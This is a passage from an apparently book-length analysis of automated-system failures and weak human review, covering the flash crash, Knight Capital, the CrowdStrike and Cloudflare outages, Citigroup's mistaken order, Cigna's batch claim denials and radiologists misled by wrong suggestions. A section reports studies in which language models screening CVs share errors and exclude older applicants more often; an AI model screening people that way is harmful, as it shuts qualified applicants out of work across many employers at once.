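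A limit that low might have interrupted legitimate trading, since the account temporarily held other positions too. But even a limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, with a loss of around $7 million. No person watching a screen could have reliably stopped it that quickly.

### How selling fed on itself in 2010

Knight's router was faulty, but automated trading can also spread harm when each program follows its instructions. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes, an event known as the flash crash. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures markets, wrote the official report. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2014), a paper first released in 2010, quotes the report at length and adds its own analysis of trading records.

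The crash started in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when prices were already volatile, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

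Trading volume is an imperfect basis for setting the pace of sales. A busy market can usually absorb more, but volume counts how often contracts change hands, not how many buyers want to keep them. High-frequency traders, whose software can buy and sell within milliseconds, absorbed some of the early sales. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms quickly bought and sold at the same price more often than did market makers, the traders who regularly offer both to buy and to sell. Such resales add to volume without adding a lasting buyer.

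A simple model shows how this could make the program speed up. Suppose other traders exchange B contracts a minute for their own reasons, and each contract that the fund sells changes hands n times within the minute, counting the fund's own sale. If the fund sells S contracts in one minute, its sales in the next are

0.09 × (B + nS).

If B is 10,000 and each contract changes hands only once, the fund's sales settle at about 990 a minute. They settle at about 1,960 a minute if each contract changes hands six times, and at 9,000 if it changes hands ten times. Above about 11 times, sales keep growing until the fund runs out of contracts or something else stops them.

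These numbers are invented, but volume per minute did rise during the crash, to nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. At the earlier volume, the same rule would have spread those sales over roughly an hour and three quarters.

By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The fund still had about 40,000 contracts to sell.

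Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. These traders were much more likely than market makers to take the last 100 contracts available at a price just before the price moved. This brings a price change forward by a few milliseconds in a calm market, but in a falling market it also uses up the remaining buy orders faster.

It may also reduce slack over time. Market makers who often lose to faster traders have reason to hold smaller stocks of contracts, which leaves them less able to absorb a large sale. Kirilenko and colleagues could not measure this effect directly because the CFTC closed academic access to the data after they published their first results. This part of their explanation is an inference from trading patterns.

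Traders spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling shares or index funds against them. Many private investors had also placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level, so falling prices triggered more sales. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40.

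The fund's program sold in proportion to volume as instructed, and the stop-loss orders triggered at the levels their owners had chosen. None of this required a broken component, which fits Leveson's account of accidents.

### Whether the pause caused the recovery

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The contract had fallen 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes, and it rose 6.4 per cent in the next 23.

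CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery, arguing that traders used the five seconds to enter, change or cancel orders, and that this brought buyers back. CME owns the exchange, so it has an obvious interest in this conclusion. But according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, and Kirilenko and colleagues recommend wider use of short pauses.

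The explanation is plausible. In continuous trading, a fast seller can take each new buy order as it arrives, so the supply of buy orders never recovers. During a pause the orders can build up, and five seconds is a long time for software that reacts in milliseconds. Kirilenko and colleagues suggest following each pause with an auction, so that traders respond together under set rules instead of racing one another.

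The pause probably did little to slow the fund's program. If trading is otherwise steady, a five-second pause removes about a twelfth of a minute's volume, so the program's target would have fallen by only about 8 per cent. If the pause helped, it did so mainly by giving buyers time to return.

However, the timing is only weak evidence that the pause stopped the fall. The exchange's software stops trading only when prices are moving abnormally, and some extreme falls would end at about that point anyway. The E-mini had dropped 5 per cent in minutes without any economic news, which gave buyers a reason to return with or without a pause. Many individual shares kept falling after 2:45 while the E-mini recovered, which slightly favours CME's explanation, but those shares also faced stop-loss sales.

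The official report and the research by Kirilenko and colleagues are not independent sources. The report's account of what triggered the crash relied partly on an early version of their analysis, so an error in that analysis could appear in both.

A better test would compare many price falls that barely triggered a pause with falls that came close but didn't trigger one. The two groups should be similar apart from the pause, so if prices recovered faster or further in the first group, the pause would be the likely reason.

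A pause that works for software may be too short for people. FOW reports that the committee thought five seconds might be too short after major news. A trader cannot find out in five seconds whether a report of a bank failure is true. A pause meant to let people check facts has to last minutes.

### Selling before a halt arrives

Traders who expect a long halt have a reason to sell before it begins. Suppose a trader has to raise cash and can sell a share now at a $1 discount. If trading halts first, the trader expects to sell at a $5 discount when the market reopens. Selling now is worthwhile if the chance of a halt is above 20 per cent. Each sale pushes the price closer to the level that triggers the halt, which gives other traders more reason to sell.

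This is known as the magnet effect. It should be weak for a five-second pause, because traders lose little if they can't sell for five seconds, but it could be much stronger for a halt that lasts the rest of the day. The flash crash is therefore a poor test of the effect, and the apparent success of its five-second pause is little evidence about longer ones.

The effect is also easy to mistake for an ordinary crash, in which selling often speeds up as prices fall. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to compare selling near a halt level with selling after an equally large fall in a similar market without a halt level.

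In a market, people and programs can anticipate a safeguard, and their response can cause the event it was meant to contain. Automatic shutdowns for petrol tanks do not have this problem, because petrol does not flow faster when a valve is about to close. A limit inside one broker's own software carries less of this risk, because other traders usually cannot see how close the broker is to it.

### Three failures compared

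Texas City, where operators had hours to act, is a useful contrast to the two trading cases.

| | Texas City, 2005 | Flash crash, 2010 | Knight Capital, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to harm | More than three hours of overfilling | Prices fell from the first minutes and reached their low in the futures market after 13 | 89 minutes from the first email to the open, then almost none |
| Input to the automated system | A transmitter that could not measure a high level | Trading volume, which the program's own sales increased | Customers' orders, without the information that they were complete |
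| Means of stopping | Operators could stop the feed, but there was no automatic shutdown | The exchange paused trading automatically | Staff could disconnect the router, but had no guidance on when to do so |

The slowest of the three was the only one that killed anyone, so speed alone does not determine how bad a failure is. In all three, the system had no input that could have contradicted it. The fund's program was unusual because its input was accurate. Volume was high, but partly because of the program's own earlier sales, so it was not independent evidence that the market could absorb more. A separate limit on price would have slowed or stopped the program as the market fell.

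Voting among several sensors, which can help in a plant, would not have helped here, because three accurate measurements of volume would all have made the program sell faster.

The comparison also shows that a stop has to be placed where the error can be detected. An exchange can detect that prices are falling abnormally fast across a whole market, but it cannot easily tell that a particular broker's order is a mistake, because each of Knight's child orders could have been genuine. Only Knight knew what its customers had asked for and could have checked the child orders against it.

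### Limits before orders reach the market

US rules already required brokers to control this risk. The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. Brokers had to start complying in July 2011, more than a year before Knight's error. As the SEC describes it in the Knight case, the rule required brokers with direct access to exchanges to:

- set credit or capital limits in advance, for each customer and for the firm as a whole, and block orders that would exceed them;
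- block orders that were erroneous in price or size, either singly or over a short period, and orders that appeared to be duplicates;
- keep a written description of these controls and review them at least once a year, with the chief executive certifying that they complied.

The rule required controls "reasonably designed" to do these things and left much of the design to the broker. Knight had controls against erroneous orders in three systems, but all of them came before the router, so they could catch a customer's mistake but not an error the router created. The SEC held that Knight also needed a control immediately before its orders went to the market. It also found that a screen showing positions after each trade did not satisfy the rule, because the screen could not block orders.

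One control did apply to the router's orders, keeping their prices within 9.5 per cent of the best market price at the time the router received the parent order. But it did not cover orders that Knight had received before the open for the opening auction, which included the 212 orders. Even if it had, it would not have limited the number of unwanted orders sent at normal prices.

Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met the rule. Its staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The auditors at Buncefield made a similar mistake when they checked that systems existed but not whether they were any good. Knight's written description of its controls also left out important trading groups, and its reviewers spent much of their time correcting it. The chief executive's certificate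 stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply, a drafting error that he did not notice.

Ten months earlier, in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had mistakenly continued to use test data after a weekend exercise, and the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

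Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty to settle the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3 per cent of what Knight lost, so it probably added little to the incentive to avoid such an error. The harm to others is a stronger reason for a rule, because Knight's orders moved prices in dozens of stocks and some other investors got worse prices as a result.

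The SEC also concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, an employee has to decide under pressure whether to stop much of the firm's business because of a fault that nobody yet understands. Judging by Knight's accounts, the guidance should probably have been to disconnect first and diagnose later. Knight Capital Group had revenues of $397 million in the third quarter of 2011, or about $6 million per trading day. Closing the entire firm for a day would have cost it less revenue than the roughly $10 million it lost in an average minute of the fault, although some customers might have left afterwards. If the alternative was a loss of $460 million, disconnecting would have been worthwhile even if staff thought there was only a 2 per cent chance that the fault was real.

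## One wrong output applied in many places at once

Knight Capital's router sent millions of wrong orders, but they all came from one firm, which could have disconnected the router. A software supplier can send one faulty file to millions of computers in thousands of organisations, whose staff may not know it has arrived.

The harm then depends on how many recipients the error reaches before someone notices the first failure and stops the release. The volume formula applies here too, with recipients in place of repeated actions. If an update goes out to a million machines at 10,000 a minute, and the supplier takes 20 minutes to notice a fault and stop the release, about 200,000 machines receive the update. If it instead reaches every machine within a minute, all one million receive it, even if the supplier responds in 2 minutes rather than 20.

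### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million of its customers' Windows computers, according to an estimate in Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports downtime at internet addresses belonging to 759 American hospitals, affecting nearly 1,100 services. More than half of these services were non-clinical or impossible to classify, so the count is a poor measure of how many patients the outage harmed.

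CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor watches a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. Between releases of new sensor code, CrowdStrike sends out small files, called Rapid Response Content, that tell the existing code which patterns to look for.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. In February 2024, the company added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels programs use to exchange data. A definitions file specified 21 inputs for each comparison, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Tests missed this because they put a wildcard, which accepts any value, in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read the missing input. The four sets of patterns that CrowdStrike released in March and April also worked without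 the 21st input.

On 19 July a new file specified a real criterion for the 21st field. CrowdStrike's automated validator was built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 inputs, so it passed the file. The sensors then tried to read a 21st input that did not exist, which took them past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

The validator checked new files against the same definitions file that engineers used to create them, so one miscount could get past both the engineers and the validator, a common-cause failure. Loading the new file on an ordinary Windows computer would probably have exposed the fault, but CrowdStrike did not do this for each new file. According to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), it relied on a stress test from March, the validator's checks and the success of the earlier files.

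CrowdStrike already released new sensor code in stages, first to its own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rapid Response Content had no such stages, because it was meant to respond quickly to new attacks. A customer who had chosen an older version of the sensor could therefore receive the faulty file at the same time as everyone else.

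The file was live from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. During those 78 minutes it crashed an average of about 109,000 machines a minute, but it did not affect computers that stayed offline the whole time.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that had already loaded it. Many crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download the corrected version. CrowdStrike advised customers to restart on a wired network, which connects faster than Wi-Fi, to give the download a better chance. If that failed, GeekWire reported, someone had to start the computer in safe mode and delete the file. An encrypted computer might also need a recovery key. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* notes that staff had to do this by hand on each machine unless their administrators could automate it.

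At 15 minutes each, a figure invented for illustration, 8.5 million repairs would have taken about 2.1 million hours of work, or roughly 1,000 working years. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and by 29 July about 99 per cent of the usual number of sensors were online. The error had spread over the network in minutes, but the repair often couldn't be sent the same way because the fault had disabled the machines that needed it.

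### A file that changed every five minutes

Sixteen months later a similar failure hit Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects other organisations' websites. One of its services uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file that lists the features, or traits, it uses. A database query generated a new version of this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each version to every machine in its network.

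Cloudflare (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, describes what happened after engineers changed the database's access permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query did not name the database it wanted, so it began to return duplicate rows from a second one. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software on each machine could hold 200. The new file exceeded that limit and the software failed. (Doubling 60 gives only 120, so the published account leaves part of the growth unexplained.)

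Cloudflare's newer software returned error pages to visitors. Its older software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots also blocked people.

By Cloudflare's timeline, the first errors appeared at 11:28 and an automated test detected them at 11:31. But staff were not confident that the file was responsible until 13:37, and they stopped distributing it at 14:24. Engineers were applying the permission change to the database gradually, so each new file could be good or bad, depending on which part of the database had produced it. The team suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again, and because Cloudflare's status page, which ran on outside systems, happened to go down too. Engineers had rolled out the database change gradually but not the files it affected, so the gradual rollout made the fault harder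 to diagnose without limiting its spread.

### Releasing to a few machines first

In a staged release, a supplier sends an update to a small group, waits, and sends it to everyone else only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the first group is 1 per cent of a million machines, and a faulty update crashes every machine that receives it. As in the simple detection model, the supplier needs 20 minutes on average to find the fault, and it can then stop the release at once. The average number of machines that crash after a wait of T minutes is

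10,000 + 990,000 × exp(−T/20).

| Wait before the full release | Chance that the fault reaches every machine | Average number of crashed machines |
|---|---|---|
| None (simultaneous release) | 100% | 1,000,000 |
| 20 minutes | 37% | 374,000 |
| 1 hour | 5% | 59,000 |
| 2 hours | 0.25% | 12,000 |

An hour's wait cuts the average damage by 94 per cent, to about 59,000 crashed machines per faulty release. About 19 in 20 faulty releases stop at 10,000 machines, but the other one still reaches a million.

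Staging also makes a fault easier to trace. If the machines with the new file are failing while those with the old one still work, the file is the likely cause, and the supplier can withdraw it before anyone understands what is wrong with it. Cloudflare's staff had no such comparison in November. They detected the failure within minutes but needed two hours to connect it to the file.

CrowdStrike's fault would have been easy to catch this way, because it crashed computers almost as soon as they loaded the file. If the company had started with a random 1 per cent of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. It would have had to watch for machines that stopped responding, since a crashed computer can't report an error. CrowdStrike now sends new content to a small test group and then to progressively larger ones, waiting at each step, and lets customers choose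 when and where to install it.

Cloudflare made a similar change for most of its internal configuration. In a 2026 follow-up, it reports that its systems now release these configuration changes gradually, monitor the network's health and automatically reverse any change that causes trouble. A machine that receives a file it cannot read should also keep using the last good one. This safeguard works even if nobody has noticed a problem, but it cannot reject a file that is readable and wrong.

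### Faults that a staged release misses

Some faults affect so few machines that the first group to receive a release may not reveal them. If a fault crashes one computer in 10,000, a first group of 10,000 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no vulnerable computer. A group of 100,000 would almost certainly contain one, which is a reason to widen a release in several steps. The early groups must also resemble the machines that receive the release later. CrowdStrike's own computers would be a poor test for a fault that affects only old hospital equipment.

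Other faults take longer to appear than the supplier is willing to wait. A program that slowly fills a computer's memory and crashes it after three days would pass any one-hour trial.

A fault can also lie dormant until something else triggers it. On 29 May 2025 Google added a feature to the system that checks whether its cloud customers are within their usage limits. It released the code region by region, but the faulty part ran only when it met a certain kind of policy, and none existed yet. According to Google's report, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, someone added such a policy on 12 June with unintended blank fields. Google's databases copied the policy worldwide within seconds, and the system crashed in every region.

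CrowdStrike's miscount had also passed through a staged release of the sensor in February, and it was not exposed until a file was sent out in July. Both companies released their code in stages but sent the data that controlled its behavior everywhere at once. According to a passage of Google's report reposted by its customer Ventrata, a switch on the new feature would have let engineers turn it on gradually, starting with internal projects, and they would have caught the fault before it reached customers.

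The pressure to skip staging is greatest for urgent security fixes, because machines stay open to attack until the fix reaches them. On 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after its November outage, Cloudflare was protecting customers against a newly disclosed weakness in React, a widely used web programming tool. *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) explains that engineers were releasing the protective change gradually when they found that an internal testing tool could not handle it. Since the tool did not affect customers, they turned it off through a system that updated the whole network within seconds. This triggered an error that had been in the code for years. The resulting outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic.

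The engineers followed the standard procedure for using a switch meant to disable faulty rules, but nobody had ever used the switch on a rule of that type. Cloudflare had begun replacing the instant system after the November outage but had not finished.

Whether to delay a security fix depends on how often fixes are faulty. Suppose attackers break into 0.2 per cent of unprotected machines every hour. In the example above, holding a fix back from 990,000 machines for an hour lets attackers break into about 1,980 of them, but it prevents an average of about 940,000 crashes if the fix is faulty. If a break-in does as much harm as a crash, waiting is worthwhile as long as more than about one fix in 475 would crash every machine. If a break-in is 100 times as harmful, the threshold rises to about one in five, and few suppliers release faulty fixes that often.

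### A living person recorded as dead

An error in records about people can spread in the same way. The US Social Security Administration, which pays public pensions, keeps records of deaths that other institutions also use. If it wrongly records a living woman as dead, her pension may stop, her bank may freeze her account and an insurer may cancel her policy. Each institution would be following a sensible rule against paying the dead, but all of them would be relying on the same wrong record.

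If the bank phones the insurer to check whether the woman is dead, the insurer will say she is. An independent check would need other evidence, such as the woman arriving at the bank with her passport.

Correcting the original record does not automatically correct the copies, just as withdrawing CrowdStrike's file did not restart the crashed computers. If ten institutions hold a copy, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of processing the correction properly, the chance that all ten do so is about 35 per cent. An institution that missed the correction may also pass its old copy on to others. An agency that logs who has received each record can at least send them the correction and ask them to confirm it.

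### Many employers using similar models

AI models can spread an error without anybody copying a record, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options, the models matched 42 per cent of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13 per cent for random guessing.

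More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The questions may explain part of this similarity, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Also, if the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will appear to share an error.

Shared errors make one model a weaker check on another. Suppose two models each get 20 per cent of questions wrong, and staff review an answer only if the models disagree. If their errors are independent and spread evenly across three wrong options, about 7 per cent of the first model's wrong answers would escape review. If the second model is also wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases, 30 per cent would escape.

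Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market. They had 20 models rate 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions, and assumed that each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers chose independently and at random, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent, of applicants would get no interviews. If all 20 used the same model, 75 per cent would get none. When each employer used a model picked at random from the 20, around 20 per cent still got none.

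Some of these applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the 20 per cent are mistakes. Kim and colleagues also found that applicants can benefit when employers use the same model, because those it favours receive several offers and can take the job they like best. But they averaged this benefit only over people who got a job. The simulated market had 60 applicants for 30 posts, so the average leaves out at least half of the applicants.

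The usual remedy for a wrong rejection is to apply elsewhere, but this helps less when employers use the same model. In the simulation, someone who applied for 30 jobs instead of one was about seven times as likely to be hired if employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they all shared a model. Employers also lose a source of feedback, because a company can learn that it misjudged a candidate when she does well at a competitor, but not if every competitor has rejected her too.

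In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) examined where the similarity comes from. They tested ten openly available models from ten companies, each in a base version, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained version, trained further to make it useful. Each model chose which of two applicants to interview, in 76 occupations and more than 120,000 trials per version. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the other applicant more than half the time.

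Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. If each model had chosen at random, about 1 per cent would have been excluded. Ten perfect judges would have excluded 50 per cent, because they would all have rejected the weaker applicant in every pair. The rise alone therefore does not show that the models made more errors, and Bone and colleagues attribute most of it to the models getting better at recognising relevant skills and experience.

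The differences by age are better evidence of error. Bone and colleagues varied an applicant's graduation date but kept the qualifications the same. The post-trained models excluded 20.1 per cent of older applicants and 14.5 per cent of younger ones. In eight of the ten models, post-training lowered an older applicant's chances. By contrast, an earlier study they cite on human hiring found that racial discrimination varied widely between employers, so an applicant who was treated unfairly by one employer had a better chance at another.

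These experiments probably overstate how alike real employers are. Every model in the 2026 study received the same instructions and short profiles instead of full CVs. Real companies write their own instructions and may have staff review the results. The models were also small enough to run on a single chip, and larger commercial models could behave differently.

Employers have little reason to fix the problem on their own. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, employers hired the best people when they all used the latest models, which were individually more accurate but made more similar errors. An employer that audits its own model can discover that the model disadvantages older applicants, but not that all the other employers are rejecting the same people. A regulator would have to run the same applications through many employers' systems and compare the rejections to find that out.

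## Human reviewers who approve outputs without checking them

An employer could have its staff review every applicant its model rejects. This protects applicants only if the staff sometimes disagree with the model and are usually right when they do. A reviewer who approves every output delays the action without catching any errors.

To challenge a wrong output, a reviewer needs enough time to examine it, some information from outside the system that produced it, the competence to interpret that information, the authority to stop the action, and the freedom to disagree without penalty. The review can be useless if any one of these is missing. For example, a doctor with enough time and full authority can't find an error in a patient's file without seeing the file. If each of the five conditions holds in 90 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all five hold in only 59 per cent.

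### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. This created an order for 58 million units of a share index, worth $444 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explain how part of the order reached the market. The two British regulators fined the subsidiary a total of £61.6 million.

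The trader did check the size of the order, in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. But the outside price feed was down that morning, so the software used a price of −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which no trader could override. The trader dismissed the other 646 with one click, without reading them all. Reading all 711 at three seconds each would have taken about 36 minutes.

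Most of the warnings concerned single orders within the basket. One concerned the basket's total value, but it reported only that the software lacked the market data to find it. The missing price feed therefore disabled both the trader's own check and the most relevant warning, a common-cause failure like the stuck gauge at Buncefield.

The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the orders. A final pop-up valued the rest at about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended, and the trader clicked "OK". This time the correct figure was on the screen, so a lack of information can't explain the approval. The trader had just dismissed one pop-up and perhaps saw the second as a formality. The Prudential Regulation Authority concluded that such alerts were not an effective control because traders could click through them too easily. Prompts that ask people to approve an AI agent's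 actions could encourage the same habit.

Citigroup's trading program split the remaining orders into small pieces to sell over the day. Automatic controls suspended many of them, but the program still sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

Two monitoring teams could have caught the error. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not pass them on. Its staff were phoning other desks and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. The second team could only report problems to others, and its software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order,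 got no answer and followed up four hours later.

At 9:07, about 11 minutes after approving the order, the trader opened a separate system that measured the desk's overall risk. It should have shown a positive position of about $1.1 billion, but it showed a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order, found the error and cancelled the order after several attempts.

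The same person had therefore missed the error on one screen and recognised it on another. The second screen did not depend on the field that had misled the trader, so it could provide evidence against the order itself (a rebutting defeater, as defined for the 1983 alarm). The trader also knew roughly what the figure should be before looking at it, whereas nobody knows in advance what a list of 711 warnings should contain.

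A hard block on the value of the whole basket would have stopped this error without human review. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion, almost 70 times the size of the intended trade. The London subsidiary added the same limit 11 days after the error. But that limit would still allow a mistaken sale of $3 billion, so the bank also needs people who can recognise smaller mistakes.

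People can also make an error worse if they see only part of what is happening. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both because they were too large. Staff on the monitoring desk had the time and authority to act, but they saw only the rejected purchase because their system did not link related orders. They split the purchase in two and resubmitted the first part, which bought 2 million shares with no limit on price and no matching sale. This pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

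### Claims denied in 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to decide whether to pay for some tests and treatments. Software compares the code for the procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it medically necessary. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically. If they do not, a doctor who works for Cigna as a medical director signs the denial.

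ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained internal documents showing that these doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours of work. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy almost 80 doctors full-time for the two months.

Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patients' records. The doctors therefore had almost no evidence that could contradict the software, and more time alone would not have helped. In the detection model, the share of errors that any delay could catch would have been close to zero.

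Cigna (2023) said such coverage misrepresented a process that speeds up payments to doctors. In a longer reply, Cigna stated that it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims involved, and that the denials make up less than 1 per cent of all its claims. The review happens after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from getting care. A doctor whose claim Cigna denies can resubmit it with a different diagnosis code, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for the unpaid amount.

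These points suggest that each denial usually does limited harm and that some are easy to reverse. They do not show that the denials are correct, and Cigna did not address the 1.2 seconds in this reply. The 94 per cent is the share of claims that no doctor needs to review. If that share also held in those two months of 2022, the 300,000 denials were the other 6 per cent of about 5 million claims.

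Cigna also maintains that PxDx only matches codes and involves no algorithms or artificial intelligence, and it denied in court that PxDx is an "algorithm" (Cigna, 2025). A fixed procedure for comparing codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word, though a simple one. The label matters little to the patient, since a wrong entry in a list can lead to a wrong denial just as a wrong prediction can.

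The cost of a real review helps explain why Cigna's doctors did so little reviewing. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives told ProPublica that denying a claim in the usual way, with a nurse and a doctor reviewing it, can cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna added the test, which would save money only if nobody examined the claims individually.

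The doctors also received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled. Cigna says that the doctors have no incentive to deny claims and that the savings go to its clients, such as employers. Even if that is true, the scorecard mildly discouraged checking, because a doctor who opened every file would have looked much slower than colleagues who did not.

Appeals could have revealed wrong denials, but Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. If a tenth of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and patients with wrong denials appealed no more often than others, Cigna would have learned of 1,500 of its 30,000 errors.

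Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, was one patient who appealed, after Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test had confirmed the deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, but documenting one would almost certainly have required a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. A single case can't show how often the denials were wrong. But the second Cigna doctor also seems to have consulted the records, so access to them was probably not enough without some independence from the first decision.

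### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Neither case shows how well reviewers catch errors when they do look, which researchers can measure by giving people deliberately wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

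The first two columns of figures show how often radiologists chose the correct category. The last column averages the two, weighted by the number of correct and wrong suggestions in the 40 cases.

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong | All 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

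Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists left more than half of the wrong suggestions uncorrected. The suggestions were right in 28 of 40 cases, or 70 per cent. Judging by the last column, someone who accepted every suggestion without looking at an image would have done better than the first two groups and about as well as the third.

This happens because reviewers also reject correct outputs. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and s the share of correct outputs that they spoil. Review improves accuracy only if

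e × c > (1 − e) × s,

which is the same as

e > s ÷ (s + c).

The very experienced group corrected 45.5 per cent of wrong suggestions but made 17.7 per cent of correct ones wrong, so its review would reduce errors only if more than 28 per cent of the suggestions were wrong. For the inexperienced group, the threshold is 51 per cent. If a system is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, reviewers who correct 45.5 per cent of its errors will reduce the total only if they introduce errors into fewer than about 1 in 100 of its correct outputs.

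The formula gives all errors equal weight, but a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary second scan. A reviewer who lowers overall accuracy may therefore still be worth having if the remaining errors are mild. If the system were wrong less often, radiologists would probably override fewer of its correct suggestions, but they might also catch fewer of its errors.

Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with no suggestion, so harder images could explain some of the difference. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this problem. Nine readers each examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks, looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating 63 per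 cent of the time without the mark and 23 per cent with it. The rate fell from 60 to 47 per cent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent for very experienced readers.

Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings, so the result for the very experienced readers is weak evidence that experts are immune. It also differs from the mammogram experiment, where wrong suggestions misled experts too. One possible reason is that an expert can inspect and dismiss a marked spot on a scan, but has to reassess the whole image to refute a suggested category.

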